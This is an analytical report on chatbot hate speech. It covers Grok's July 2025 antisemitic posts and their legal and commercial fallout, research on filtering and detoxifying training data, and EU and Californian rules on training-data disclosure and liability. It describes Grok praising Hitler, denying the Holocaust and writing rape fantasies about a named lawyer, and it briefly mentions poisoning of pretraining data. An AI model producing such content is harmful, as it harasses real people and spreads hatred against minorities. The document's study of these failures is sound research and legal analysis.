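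On the available evidence, the clearest fault is that xAI released those instructions without catching what they did. Removing every antisemitic page from a web-scale corpus would be slow and expensive, and might have side effects. Testing the new instructions on a few hundred old threads from X would have taken hours, and would very probably have caught a failure as frequent as the one in July. If 5 per cent of replies turn hateful, as in the table, the chance that 200 test threads all come back clean is 0.95^200, or about one in 29,000.

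xAI can object that it hadn't chosen those instructions, since old code had brought them back by accident. That would be a decent excuse for a first accident. By July 2025, xAI had already had to explain a stray instruction in February and another in May. The risk from users was hardly news, either. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had praised Hitler in 2016, less than 24 hours after its release, because Twitter users baited it. Microsoft took it offline and apologised.

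xAI controlled the corpus, the post-training and the prompt, so it makes little difference to who answers for the text which of the three was most at fault, though the cause matters a great deal for deciding what to repair.

### Who paid for it

The Online Hate Prevention Institute observed white supremacists treating Grok's posts as a revelation of the truth, and marketing that presents such chatbots as sources of knowledge contributed to this. Some users had Grok write detailed fantasies about raping Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, who said he was considering a lawsuit.

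xAI deleted some of the posts, stopped Grok's text replies for a time and apologised. It didn't name anyone as responsible for the July update. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced her resignation the day after the posts, but gave no reason for it, and Ha notes that the departure had reportedly been months in the making.

The government contract that xAI lost was only postponed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, had been planning to offer Grok to federal agencies. Its leaders were still keen a week after the Hitler posts. One employee, whose account Futurism repeats, reacted with disbelief, asking, "Do you not read a newspaper?" Shortly before GSA announced the offering, staff were told to remove Grok from it. The official reason is unclear, and the link to the antisemitic posts is based on what employees told Wired. FedScoop reported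 in August that a reseller had also dropped xAI from its federal listings. On September 25, 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement to offer Grok at 42 cents per organisation until March 2027.

On July 14, 2025, six days after Grok had recommended Hitler, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the department to ask, among other things, who would be "held accountable for any program failures related to Grok" (Senator Warren's office, 2025, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*). The incident did not stop the Pentagon from using Grok, which it had added to its staff's AI platform by August 2026.

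Governments abroad acted faster, though mostly over other posts from the same days. A Turkish court ordered a block on access to Grok and the removal of 50 posts because the bot had insulted President Erdoğan, members of his family and Atatürk. NPR describes the result as a block on some access. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, spoke of a new level of hate speech and called for an EU investigation after Grok posted obscene abuse of the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Both governments were responding to insults against national leaders, so these cases provide little evidence about who will act when the target is a minority with no government to complain on its behalf.

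France is the main exception. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, one of the oldest claims in Holocaust denial. Paris prosecutors added the matter to an existing investigation of X. The investigation later expanded to include sexual deepfakes, so a headline about "the French case" may refer to those or to the hateful text.

The European Commission opened an inquiry into Grok in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how large platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. Poland had asked for one over text six months earlier, but this inquiry followed the wave of sexualised pictures, and it concentrates on whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content of that kind. Its reasoning could carry over, because a company that must assess the risks of a chatbot's pictures before releasing it must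 presumably do the same for its sentences. (The German order over Campact did concern text, but the text was a false claim about funding.)

The newest American cases are all about images. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards let users make sexualised pictures of people without their consent. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that New Mexico then sued both the companies and Musk personally, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies disregarded warnings from staff. Proof of such warnings would also be powerful evidence in a case about text, because it would show what the company knew. These suits leave out praise of Hitler, probably because a state suing over it would have to get past the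 First Amendment.

### How often current chatbots do it

Famous incidents are a poor guide to how models ordinarily behave, because people share the worst screenshots. The broadest recent test is the January 28, 2026 AI Index from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Adler reports in *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* that the League tested six leading models in more than 25,000 chats on 37 subtopics, and used both people and AI systems to assess the answers. Claude performed best and Grok worst.

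The index measures how well models detect and counter antisemitic and extremist material. A chatbot can score badly by rebutting such material weakly, even if it never affirms it. The scores also depend on the League's definitions, which cover bias against Zionism as well as bias against Jews, and people disagree about where criticism of Israel fits. Models also change quickly, and xAI alone has released five versions of Grok since the index came out.

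In an earlier round of testing, in March 2025, the League asked whether answers from Meta's model Llama revealed a "latent level of antisemitism" in its training data, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Language Models Promote Antisemitism and Anti-Israel Bias, ADL Warns* (2025). Testing the model's answers can't settle this, because weak post-training would produce the same answers in a model trained on an ordinary corpus.

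FitzGerald, of the Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues asked several chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. They posed as someone "casually curious", such as a person whose relative has just claimed that planes are spraying poison. Some chatbots challenged the theories and others went along with them, and the same chatbot could challenge one theory more firmly than another. The safeguards seemed strongest for racist theories and for theories about national traumas such as 9/11. The web is full of theories about both 9/11 and the Kennedy assassination, so if a chatbot rejects those about 9/11 but entertains those about Kennedy, the most likely reason is that its maker worked harder on the 9/11 theories. The models tested are old, and one was Grok-2 Mini in its "Fun Mode", which xAI withdrew in December 2024.

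Two organisations have run smaller checks. Full Fact put false claims that were circulating online to several chatbots and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, which suggests that the corrections came from live search. Others kept repeating the mistake. Most of the errors Full Fact describes involve faked pictures and war footage and contain no hatred. Conspiracy Watch, a French observatory, tested whether chatbots cited decent sources and, like the League's index, whether they could recognise hateful ideas, in this case whether they identified the Great Replacement, a theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, as antisemitic.

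None of these tests gives the rate at which a leading chatbot affirms Holocaust denial to an ordinary user, and tests of this size can't detect a rare failure. If a chatbot does it with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no cases at all in $n$ independent chats is

$$(1-p)^n$$

This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. With 25,000 chats split evenly among six models, each gets about 4,200. A model that never affirmed denial in those chats could still do so about once in 1,400 similar ones.

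If one in a hundred of the invented chatbot's 50 million daily answers is about Jews or the Holocaust, the chatbot could get a perfect score on a test of that size and still affirm Holocaust denial about 350 times a day. The true number could also be close to zero, especially since testers tend to ask harder questions than the public does. The company could quickly get a more precise estimate by checking a large random sample of its traffic.

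## Could better training data have prevented it?

A company is more clearly at fault for its chatbot's hateful text if it passed up an affordable step that would have prevented it. Cleaning the training data seems like an obvious step, since a model trained on little Holocaust denial should produce little of it. Researchers have tested this idea since about 2020, and it holds up fairly well for base models. The benefit is much less certain for chatbots that have gone through post-training, and in one experiment the model with the cleanest data behaved worse.

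### What the early audits found

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2. They used Perspective, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. It rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, or about 340,000 out of 8 million. OpenAI had already excluded a list of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits. Even so, Reddit users had shared at least 40,000 of the documents on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which it banned. (Some were probably ordinary news stories that the members wanted to complain about.)

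Common Crawl contained similar material. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors over 5.8 million pages from the archive's late-2020 crawl. The detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages, or about 235,000 to 372,000 pages each. One flagged racial slurs, another also flagged racially charged conspiracy theories, and the third flagged many pornographic sites that described violence against particular ethnic groups.

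Neither audit counted the pages that affirm a conspiracy theory, many of which are politely written. Because of the audits, though, a company training on Common Crawl since 2021 has had little basis for claiming to be surprised by the hate speech in it.

### How filters fail

The simplest filter deletes every page that contains a word on a list. C4's builders used a list written to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. This filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

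The list also removed much text by and about minorities. Using software that guesses a writer's dialect, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These percentages are rough because the software learned the dialects from tweets, but the gap is very wide. Among pages mentioning the identities they checked, those mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed, including some about same-sex marriage. Such a filter can defeat its purpose. If it deletes what gay people write about their lives but keeps a politely worded essay against them, the model learns about gay people from the essay. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all.

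A list aimed at racism instead of pornography can also flag harmless text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran one over pages from Common Crawl in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, and its five most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to". Those terms would flag a history of the slave trade or a wedding announcement.

Classifiers do better because they learn from whole examples that people have labelled. But they also learn the labellers' habits, and Gehman and colleagues warn that classifiers overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". Results also vary between classifiers. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, one classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged.

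Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when it is looking for something rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one page in 1,000 affirms a conspiracy theory, and that a classifier catches 90% of those pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million pages, it removes 900 bad ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of what it deletes should have stayed. In a pool the size of Olmo 3's, with 9.7 billion documents, it would still leave 970,000 bad pages behind. (People who plant text can also disguise it as ordinary writing, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how much of it survives filtering.)

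Developers also use classifiers that look for good writing, but these are a poor substitute for a hate filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one to prefer text like Wikipedia's, and it discarded 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of the harmful ones. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that this kind of filter made models' output more toxic. Part of the reason may be that books score well for quality and contain a lot of swearing and sex.

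A developer can also judge pages by the website they come from. For Holocaust denial, this works better than the other methods, because a forum devoted to denial is easy to identify even if its members write politely. It can't help with denial on a site such as X, which also hosts all kinds of other content. Lists of bad sites also contain errors. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, used a well-known blocklist only to label pages and left it to users to remove them, mainly because the list included harmless sites.

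### Three remedies from 2021

Levy and colleagues ended their study of GPT-2 with three proposals: keep conspiracy theories out of the training data, outnumber them with accurate text on the same subjects, and build smaller models.

For the first, they suggested collecting text only from reliable sources, though they admitted that this could mean less data and worse writing. Google had built BERT that way, from Wikipedia and books, before developers turned to the web for more text. Giving up web text would make models worse. When Longpre and colleagues removed Common Crawl from the Pile, a mixed corpus, the resulting model did 4.8% worse at answering questions. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a conspiracy theory, which Levy and colleagues point out is hard for a reader who doesn't know the subject. A theory about last week's election is much harder to classify than Holocaust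 denial.

The second proposal depends on proportions. If a corpus has $d$ pages that affirm a theory and $a$ accurate pages on the same subject, the theory's share is

$$\frac{d}{a+d}$$

With 1,000 pages of denial and 9,000 accurate ones, denial makes up 10% of the pages. A developer who only added accurate pages would need another 990,000 to bring that down to 0.1%. If a filter first removed 900 of the denial pages, the developer would need to add only 90,900. Filtering and adding accurate pages therefore work much better in combination than either does alone.

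This second proposal has held up best, because a language model can now write the extra text. There is also some evidence that even a small share of good text can reduce toxic output. Wikipedia makes up only about 2% of the Pile, but leaving it out raised Longpre and colleagues' measure of toxic output by about 4%. The weakness is that the proportions of text in the training data indicate only how a model behaves on average. GPT-3 could describe QAnon neutrally, but it still gave conspiratorial answers when the prompt began with three slanted examples.

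The third proposal has held up least well. GPT-3 was already about 230 times larger than the biggest version of GPT-2 that Levy and colleagues tested, and developers have kept building large models because they are more useful.

### What cleaning does to a model

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing the corpus between runs. In one set of runs, they removed pages from C4 that Perspective scored above a chosen limit. The stricter the limit, the less toxic text the models produced, but the worse they became at recognising toxic text written by others. They also answered ordinary questions less well:

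| Pages removed | Share of C4 removed | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 2% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 5% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 24% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 39% | −2.7 |

The performance lost by filtering may come from having less text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on much smaller models by deleting the toxic 3.39% of sentences from one copy of a corpus and the same number of harmless sentences from another. Models trained on the two copies showed the same slight drop in performance, but only deleting the toxic sentences produced the full reduction in bias. If that holds for larger models, a developer could replace the deleted pages with other text and lose very little performance.

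The worse recognition is more troubling, because a model has to recognise hatred in order to refuse it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried adding toxic text on purpose. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, plus up to 25% of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, the same collection that Yannic Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. Then they applied several corrections and had Perspective score the models' continuations of prompts about minorities and other groups. Lower scores, out of 100, are better:

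| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Telling the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity away from it as the model generates text. Training on 4chan posts made the model worse when no correction was applied, but with every correction in the table, it did better than the model trained without the posts. Its advantage was small with another common method, training on sample answers.

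Li and colleagues think this happens because a model that rarely sees toxic text stores the idea mixed up with others. A model has more concepts than it has independent directions to put them in, so the directions overlap. They measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are arrows of length 1 in the directions of concept $i$ and another concept $j$. The result is 0 if concept $i$ is at right angles to every other concept and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity and religion had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one step away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 of a step along religion, and its answers about religion would get worse. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it.

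The benefit under steering shrank beyond 10%. Strong steering raised the model's perplexity on ordinary web text from about 14 to 25, so the 2.6 in the table came with noticeably worse writing, though weak steering did little damage. Perspective measures toxicity, which doesn't include politely worded conspiracy theories. The study also doesn't vindicate Kilcher, because he applied no correction afterwards.

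In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus, gave each the same safety post-training, and then trained it briefly on school maths problems. They then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the one pretrained on only the safest pages. The researchers suspect that the second model had never learned to handle dangerous subjects.

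Maini and colleagues then had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe pages to explain what was wrong with them. Putting the material back in this form lowered the figure to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it to 20.0%. Marking unsafe passages with a special tag, and having the model avoid text likely to lead to that tag, lowered it to about 8%. The requests behind these figures concerned things like fraud and hacking as well as discrimination, so the figures are not rates of hate speech.

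### Rewriting instead of deleting

Rewriting toxic text is attractive because it keeps the subject in the corpus. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites only the toxic parts of each text. It cut the largest GPT-2 model's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. In the *BabyLMs* experiment, rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the model that did the rewriting introduced its own biases. Both results may be right, since one study measured toxic output and the other measured bias.

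Rewriting training data can also damage good history. One of Maini and colleagues' published examples starts from a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, a plain historical record with nothing hateful in it. The rewritten version begins with a parent telling a child that "some people in our country did very hurtful things to others". The opening mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. The models' general test scores didn't fall, but a developer who rewrote pages about the Holocaust this way would want to check that they kept the names, dates and numbers, which are needed to answer deniers.

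Any treatment of the corpus may face a more basic limit. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out text related to biological weapons gives a model lasting protection against misuse, but filtering for toxicity doesn't have the same effect. A plausible reason is that building a weapon requires technical facts that a model can't easily guess, while Holocaust denial requires hardly any. A model that has learned that the Holocaust happened can generate the denial by negating that fact. Filtering should work better against deniers' more specific false claims, such as the claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, because a model is unlikely to produce those without having seen them.

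### Correcting the model or checking its answers

A developer can also leave the corpus alone and modify the model or its answers. Gehman and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on GPT-2. They gave the model harmless openings, let it continue each one 25 times, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. With ordinary GPT-2, this happened for 48% of the openings. Blocking a list of bad words only reduced the rate to 43%, while further training on non-toxic documents reduced it to 23%. An early form of steering had the lowest rate, 17%, but it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for ordinary GPT-2. The researchers therefore ran it only ten times per opening, which gave it fewer chances to produce something toxic and makes its result look better than it would have with 25.

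Those results are six years old, and post-training has improved greatly since, but it is still easier to undo than it looks. All of Maini and colleagues' models seemed safe right after their safety training. Unsafe behaviour appeared only after further training on maths problems that contained nothing harmful. This matters most when a customer adapts a model or when its maker publishes the weights.

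The last option is to have a second program check each answer before the user sees it. The program could catch denial whether the model memorised it, generalised it or picked it up from a live search. The invented chatbot from earlier affirms denial in about 50 of its 50 million daily answers. A program that caught 90% of those would let about five through. If it also wrongly blocked one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would stop about 5,000 of them a day, quite possibly including history lessons.

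| Precaution | What it reduces | What remains | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the corpus | Hateful text from the base model, especially copied passages | Pages the filter missed, and claims the model can put together itself | Lost text, often by or about minorities; correcting a mistake may mean pretraining again |
| Post-training | Hateful answers to both ordinary and leading questions | What the model learned in pretraining, which later training can bring out | Staff time, and refusals of harmless questions |
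| Checking answers | Bad answers from any source | Answers the checker misses, and copies of the model that run without it | Extra computing for every answer, and good answers blocked by mistake |

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that interest in filtering training data surged after Bender and colleagues' criticisms in 2021, then declined as developers turned to post-training. This is probably partly because a company can improve a checker in days, while a mistake in the corpus may stay in the model until the next pretraining run.

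### What to expect of a developer in 2026

GPT-2 had no post-training to correct what it learned from its corpus, so better data was one of the few precautions available. Gehman and colleagues' evidence suggests it would have prevented a good part of the toxic output. A company releasing a chatbot today has more ways to prevent the same output, and most of them are cheaper than perfecting the corpus.

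*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining still relies on simple filters for particular web addresses and explicit profanity. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described removing duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal details from the corpus, then training a separate model for safety and combining what it had learned with the main model. Filters for individual harms are still to come. A developer that hasn't filtered specifically for Holocaust denial is therefore probably no worse than many of its competitors, though the whole industry could be careless.

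Some precautions are cheap enough that Hand's formula would very likely require them. A developer should know roughly what is in its corpus by running more than one detector over a random sample and having people read some of the flagged pages. Two academics did this for 5.8 million pages in 2021, so a company that spends millions on training can too. The developer should not depend on a word list. It should also exclude sites devoted to denial, or at least label their pages so that the model learns them as examples of denial. Longpre and colleagues' results with their mildest filter suggest that removing the worst 2% of pages does not reduce a model's general ability.

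Fine-tuning data deserves much closer inspection, because there is less of it and each page has more effect. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that mixing a small share of unsafe examples into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its rate of toxic answers on one test from 32.0% to 40.7%. The developer should also train the finished chatbot to handle questions about well-known hateful theories, including leading questions, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions. If the chatbot posts in public, it seems reasonable to demand a check on each answer before it appears.

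It is unclear whether a careful developer must remove as much toxic text as it can. Li and colleagues' results suggest that keeping some could be the more careful choice if good post-training follows. Researchers also disagree about how well rewriting toxic text works, and nobody has published the right proportion of it for a leading model. The pretraining experiments by Longpre, Li and Maini and their colleagues all used models with fewer than two billion parameters. A company could fairly defend either keeping or removing toxic text if it had tested the alternatives on its own small models, but it would find it harder to defend a corpus it had never examined.

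Developers that publish their models' weights have a stronger reason to improve the training data, because every copy includes what the model learned in pretraining but not a separate program that checks its answers.

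## Who must disclose the data and prove the cause?

Someone who sues over a chatbot's text usually has to prove what caused the harm, but the company holds nearly all the evidence. It has the training corpus, the logs of what the chatbot told other people, and the system prompt in use at the time. The claimant may have only a screenshot, which is partly why Robby Starbuck cited a chatbot's statements about itself in his case against Google.

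A claimant may have to prove that something in the training data led the model to write the offending text, and that the text hurt somebody. Of these, a defamation claimant has to prove only the harm, because a false accusation is just as false if the model made it up. A claimant who accuses the company of choosing its training data carelessly has to prove both, and can't do so without knowing what the data contained.

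Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, but the claimant then depends on the company's own search. In a copyright case in California, Meta disclosed nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge thought it "rather fanciful" that there were only nine. A public record of the training data would help claimants decide what to ask for and notice when an answer was incomplete.

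### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summary should help people with legitimate interests enforce their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026.

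Companies fill in a template stating how much data they used, where it came from, and how they removed illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Companies report the amount of data as a size band, which is almost useless for comparing models. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit, so GPT-5.5 is in the same band as an open model with three billion parameters.

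Questions about websites are much more likely to be answered. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, companies must name the 10% of domains from which they scraped the most content. Smaller firms must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company crawled 20 million domains, it would have to list two million. Most websites are small, so a busy Holocaust-denial forum with years of posts might well be on that list. A site with one long essay probably wouldn't be, and a small firm's list of 1,000 domains would probably omit the forum too.

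Even a complete list wouldn't reveal which posts from X the company used. It might also leave out the name of a forum whose pages came only from Common Crawl, because the template's question about domains is in the section on crawlers run by or for the company, while Common Crawl belongs under public datasets.

So far, the big companies haven't provided such lists. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes domains by category, including "community and general-interest sites". A denial forum is a community site, so OpenAI could have given this answer whether it had used dozens of such forums or none. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names X and confirms that xAI trained this version of Grok on X posts, but otherwise it also lists categories.

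Both companies say they screen out illegal content with keyword rules and classifiers. Neither says whether this includes Holocaust denial, which is a crime in some EU countries. Their statements do not cover conspiracy theories that break no law.

Blankvoort and colleagues grade these summaries on up to 242 points, such as whether the company has named its crawler, and give more weight to the points they consider important. In January 2026 they found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By August, when enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, where two of them work, had found 39 summaries across all providers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the 39 listed the specific websites the provider had crawled. Most providers mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the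 version, so nobody could look up which pages those providers had available.

The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries and believes another 46 models should have one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. GPT-5.5 got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A and an A+. The comparison slightly favors Apertus because its developers used public datasets and ran no crawler, and the lab doesn't mark down a summary for questions that don't apply. But the missing domain names are a clear omission however one weighs the answers. The EU's AI Office is reportedly investigating whether companies have complied.

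### California's list, and xAI's lawsuit

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train generative AI systems released since 2022 and offered to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), goes through the summary's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether and why it cleaned them. The law doesn't require a list of domains, and none of the topics concerns hateful or false material. It also has no penalties, so the state would probably have to rely on its unfair competition law to enforce it.

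OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists the company's sources as publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That list would not help anyone find out whether a particular forum was in the corpus. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, complains that Anthropic's disclosure appeared to be entirely AI-written, and that its competitors don't seem to take the law seriously either.

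xAI sued to block even this much. Its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets. It also calls the law too vague. California replies that these are factual disclosures about a product, that they help people judge where its biases come from, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

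In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while xAI's case proceeds. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal's view that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, so the law remains in force.

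The secrecy argument is reasonable for the exact mix of sources in a corpus, which developers spend a lot of money working out. It is much weaker for the name of one conspiracy forum, because a rival would gain very little from knowing whether xAI had included it. xAI has also published a six-page summary for the EU that contains much of the same information. But at the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest reasonably asked where California's power to demand information would end. A state that could make a company list every hateful site in its corpus might also want to know how the company treats particular newspapers.

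### The Product Liability Directive

A court can demand far more detail for a particular case than public summaries provide. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets new rules for such demands in claims over defective products. It covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026, and it counts software as a product. A chatbot already on sale by then stays under the old rules until its maker substantially modifies it, which can happen through an update.

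Liability under the directive is strict, but the claimant still has to prove the defect and the damage it caused. The damage must be death or personal injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Harm to reputation or dignity doesn't count. The recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) in the pre-publication text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), add that privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under the directive, though people can still sue over them under other laws.

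Under the directive, personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A Holocaust survivor might therefore have a claim if a chatbot's denial caused trauma that needed treatment and there was medical evidence of the link, but distress alone would not be enough. If national law allows it, compensation could also cover the resulting suffering. Organisations can't claim, so Campact and the Munich publisher couldn't have used the directive even if it had applied to their cases.

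Anyone suing over text faces a further obstacle, because the recitals state that information is not a product and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive. A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker would argue that a false answer is bad information too. The claimant would reply that an e-book contains only what somebody wrote in it, whereas a fault in the chatbot's software caused it to generate the false answer. The recitals give this reply some support, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product that can behave unexpectedly would be liable for its harmful behaviour, but no court has yet settled the point.

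If a claim does fall under the directive, the claimant gets considerable help with the evidence. Once they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. The company may even have to compile what it has into a new document. For instance, a court could ask for every page in the corpus that mentions the claimant, which would be much more proportionate than asking for the whole corpus.

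The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent that kind of harm. The recitals mention products that lack the logging required by law.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link. If the case is technically difficult and the claimant would still face excessive difficulty proving it after the company has disclosed its evidence, they need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. One example in the recitals is a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

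A missing or vague training summary probably wouldn't trigger the presumption about safety rules, because the summary exists to inform people, not to prevent injuries. But a company can't use its terms of service to escape the directive, and a warning that answers may be wrong doesn't make a defective product safe. The company also can't pay the victim less because a propagandist planted the text the model learned from. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue for well-known conspiracy theories, since researchers have been finding them in models' output for years.

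### Records that developers publish by choice

Years before these laws, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed fuller records in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. They suggested that every dataset come with a document like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the builder answers questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, who maintains it, and whether any of it is offensive, insulting or threatening. For a large web corpus, the answer to that last question is nearly always yes, so the datasheet is helpful only if the builder also describes what they found and what they left in.

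In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets published by others, most of them for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites had left out the licence more than 70% of the time and often gave the wrong one. An audit like this can help a claimant find out who built a dataset and from what. But the group looked mainly at licences rather than hateful content, and it could examine only public datasets.

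Voluntary records are also incomplete. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study that found only 44.2% of models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, a short description of how the model works and how its makers trained it.

A fully open corpus, such as the one the Allen Institute published for Olmo, is far more informative than any description because anyone can search it for a name or a forum. But it doesn't include the system prompt, the logs or live search results. Searching an open corpus wouldn't have revealed why Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball, because the cause was a change to its instructions.

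### Does openness punish honest developers?

Developers who publish their corpora can object that doing so gives claimants evidence against them, while a rival that keeps worse data secret is safer from liability. Suppose, using invented figures, that two chatbots each cause someone €100,000 of harm, and that the claimant has a 60 per cent chance of proving the case if the corpus is open and 10 per cent if it is closed. On average, the open developer would pay €60,000 and the closed one €10,000, so publishing the corpus costs the developer an extra €50,000 per claim. Many of the most open developers are nonprofits or small firms, which are least able to afford this.

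The directive discourages secrecy by making it expensive. If a court presumes a defect because the closed company refuses to disclose its evidence, and this raises the claimant's chance of winning to 70 per cent, the company's expected payout is €70,000, and it would have done better to be open. But the directive covers only some kinds of damage, and a company that shows its corpus to one claimant under a confidentiality order can still hide it from everyone else.

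Another answer is to make all developers disclose the same things, as the EU and California have tried to do. Secrecy would be less of an advantage if regulators required actual lists of domains. Companies can now meet the requirements with vague categories, so an open developer still discloses much more than it has to.

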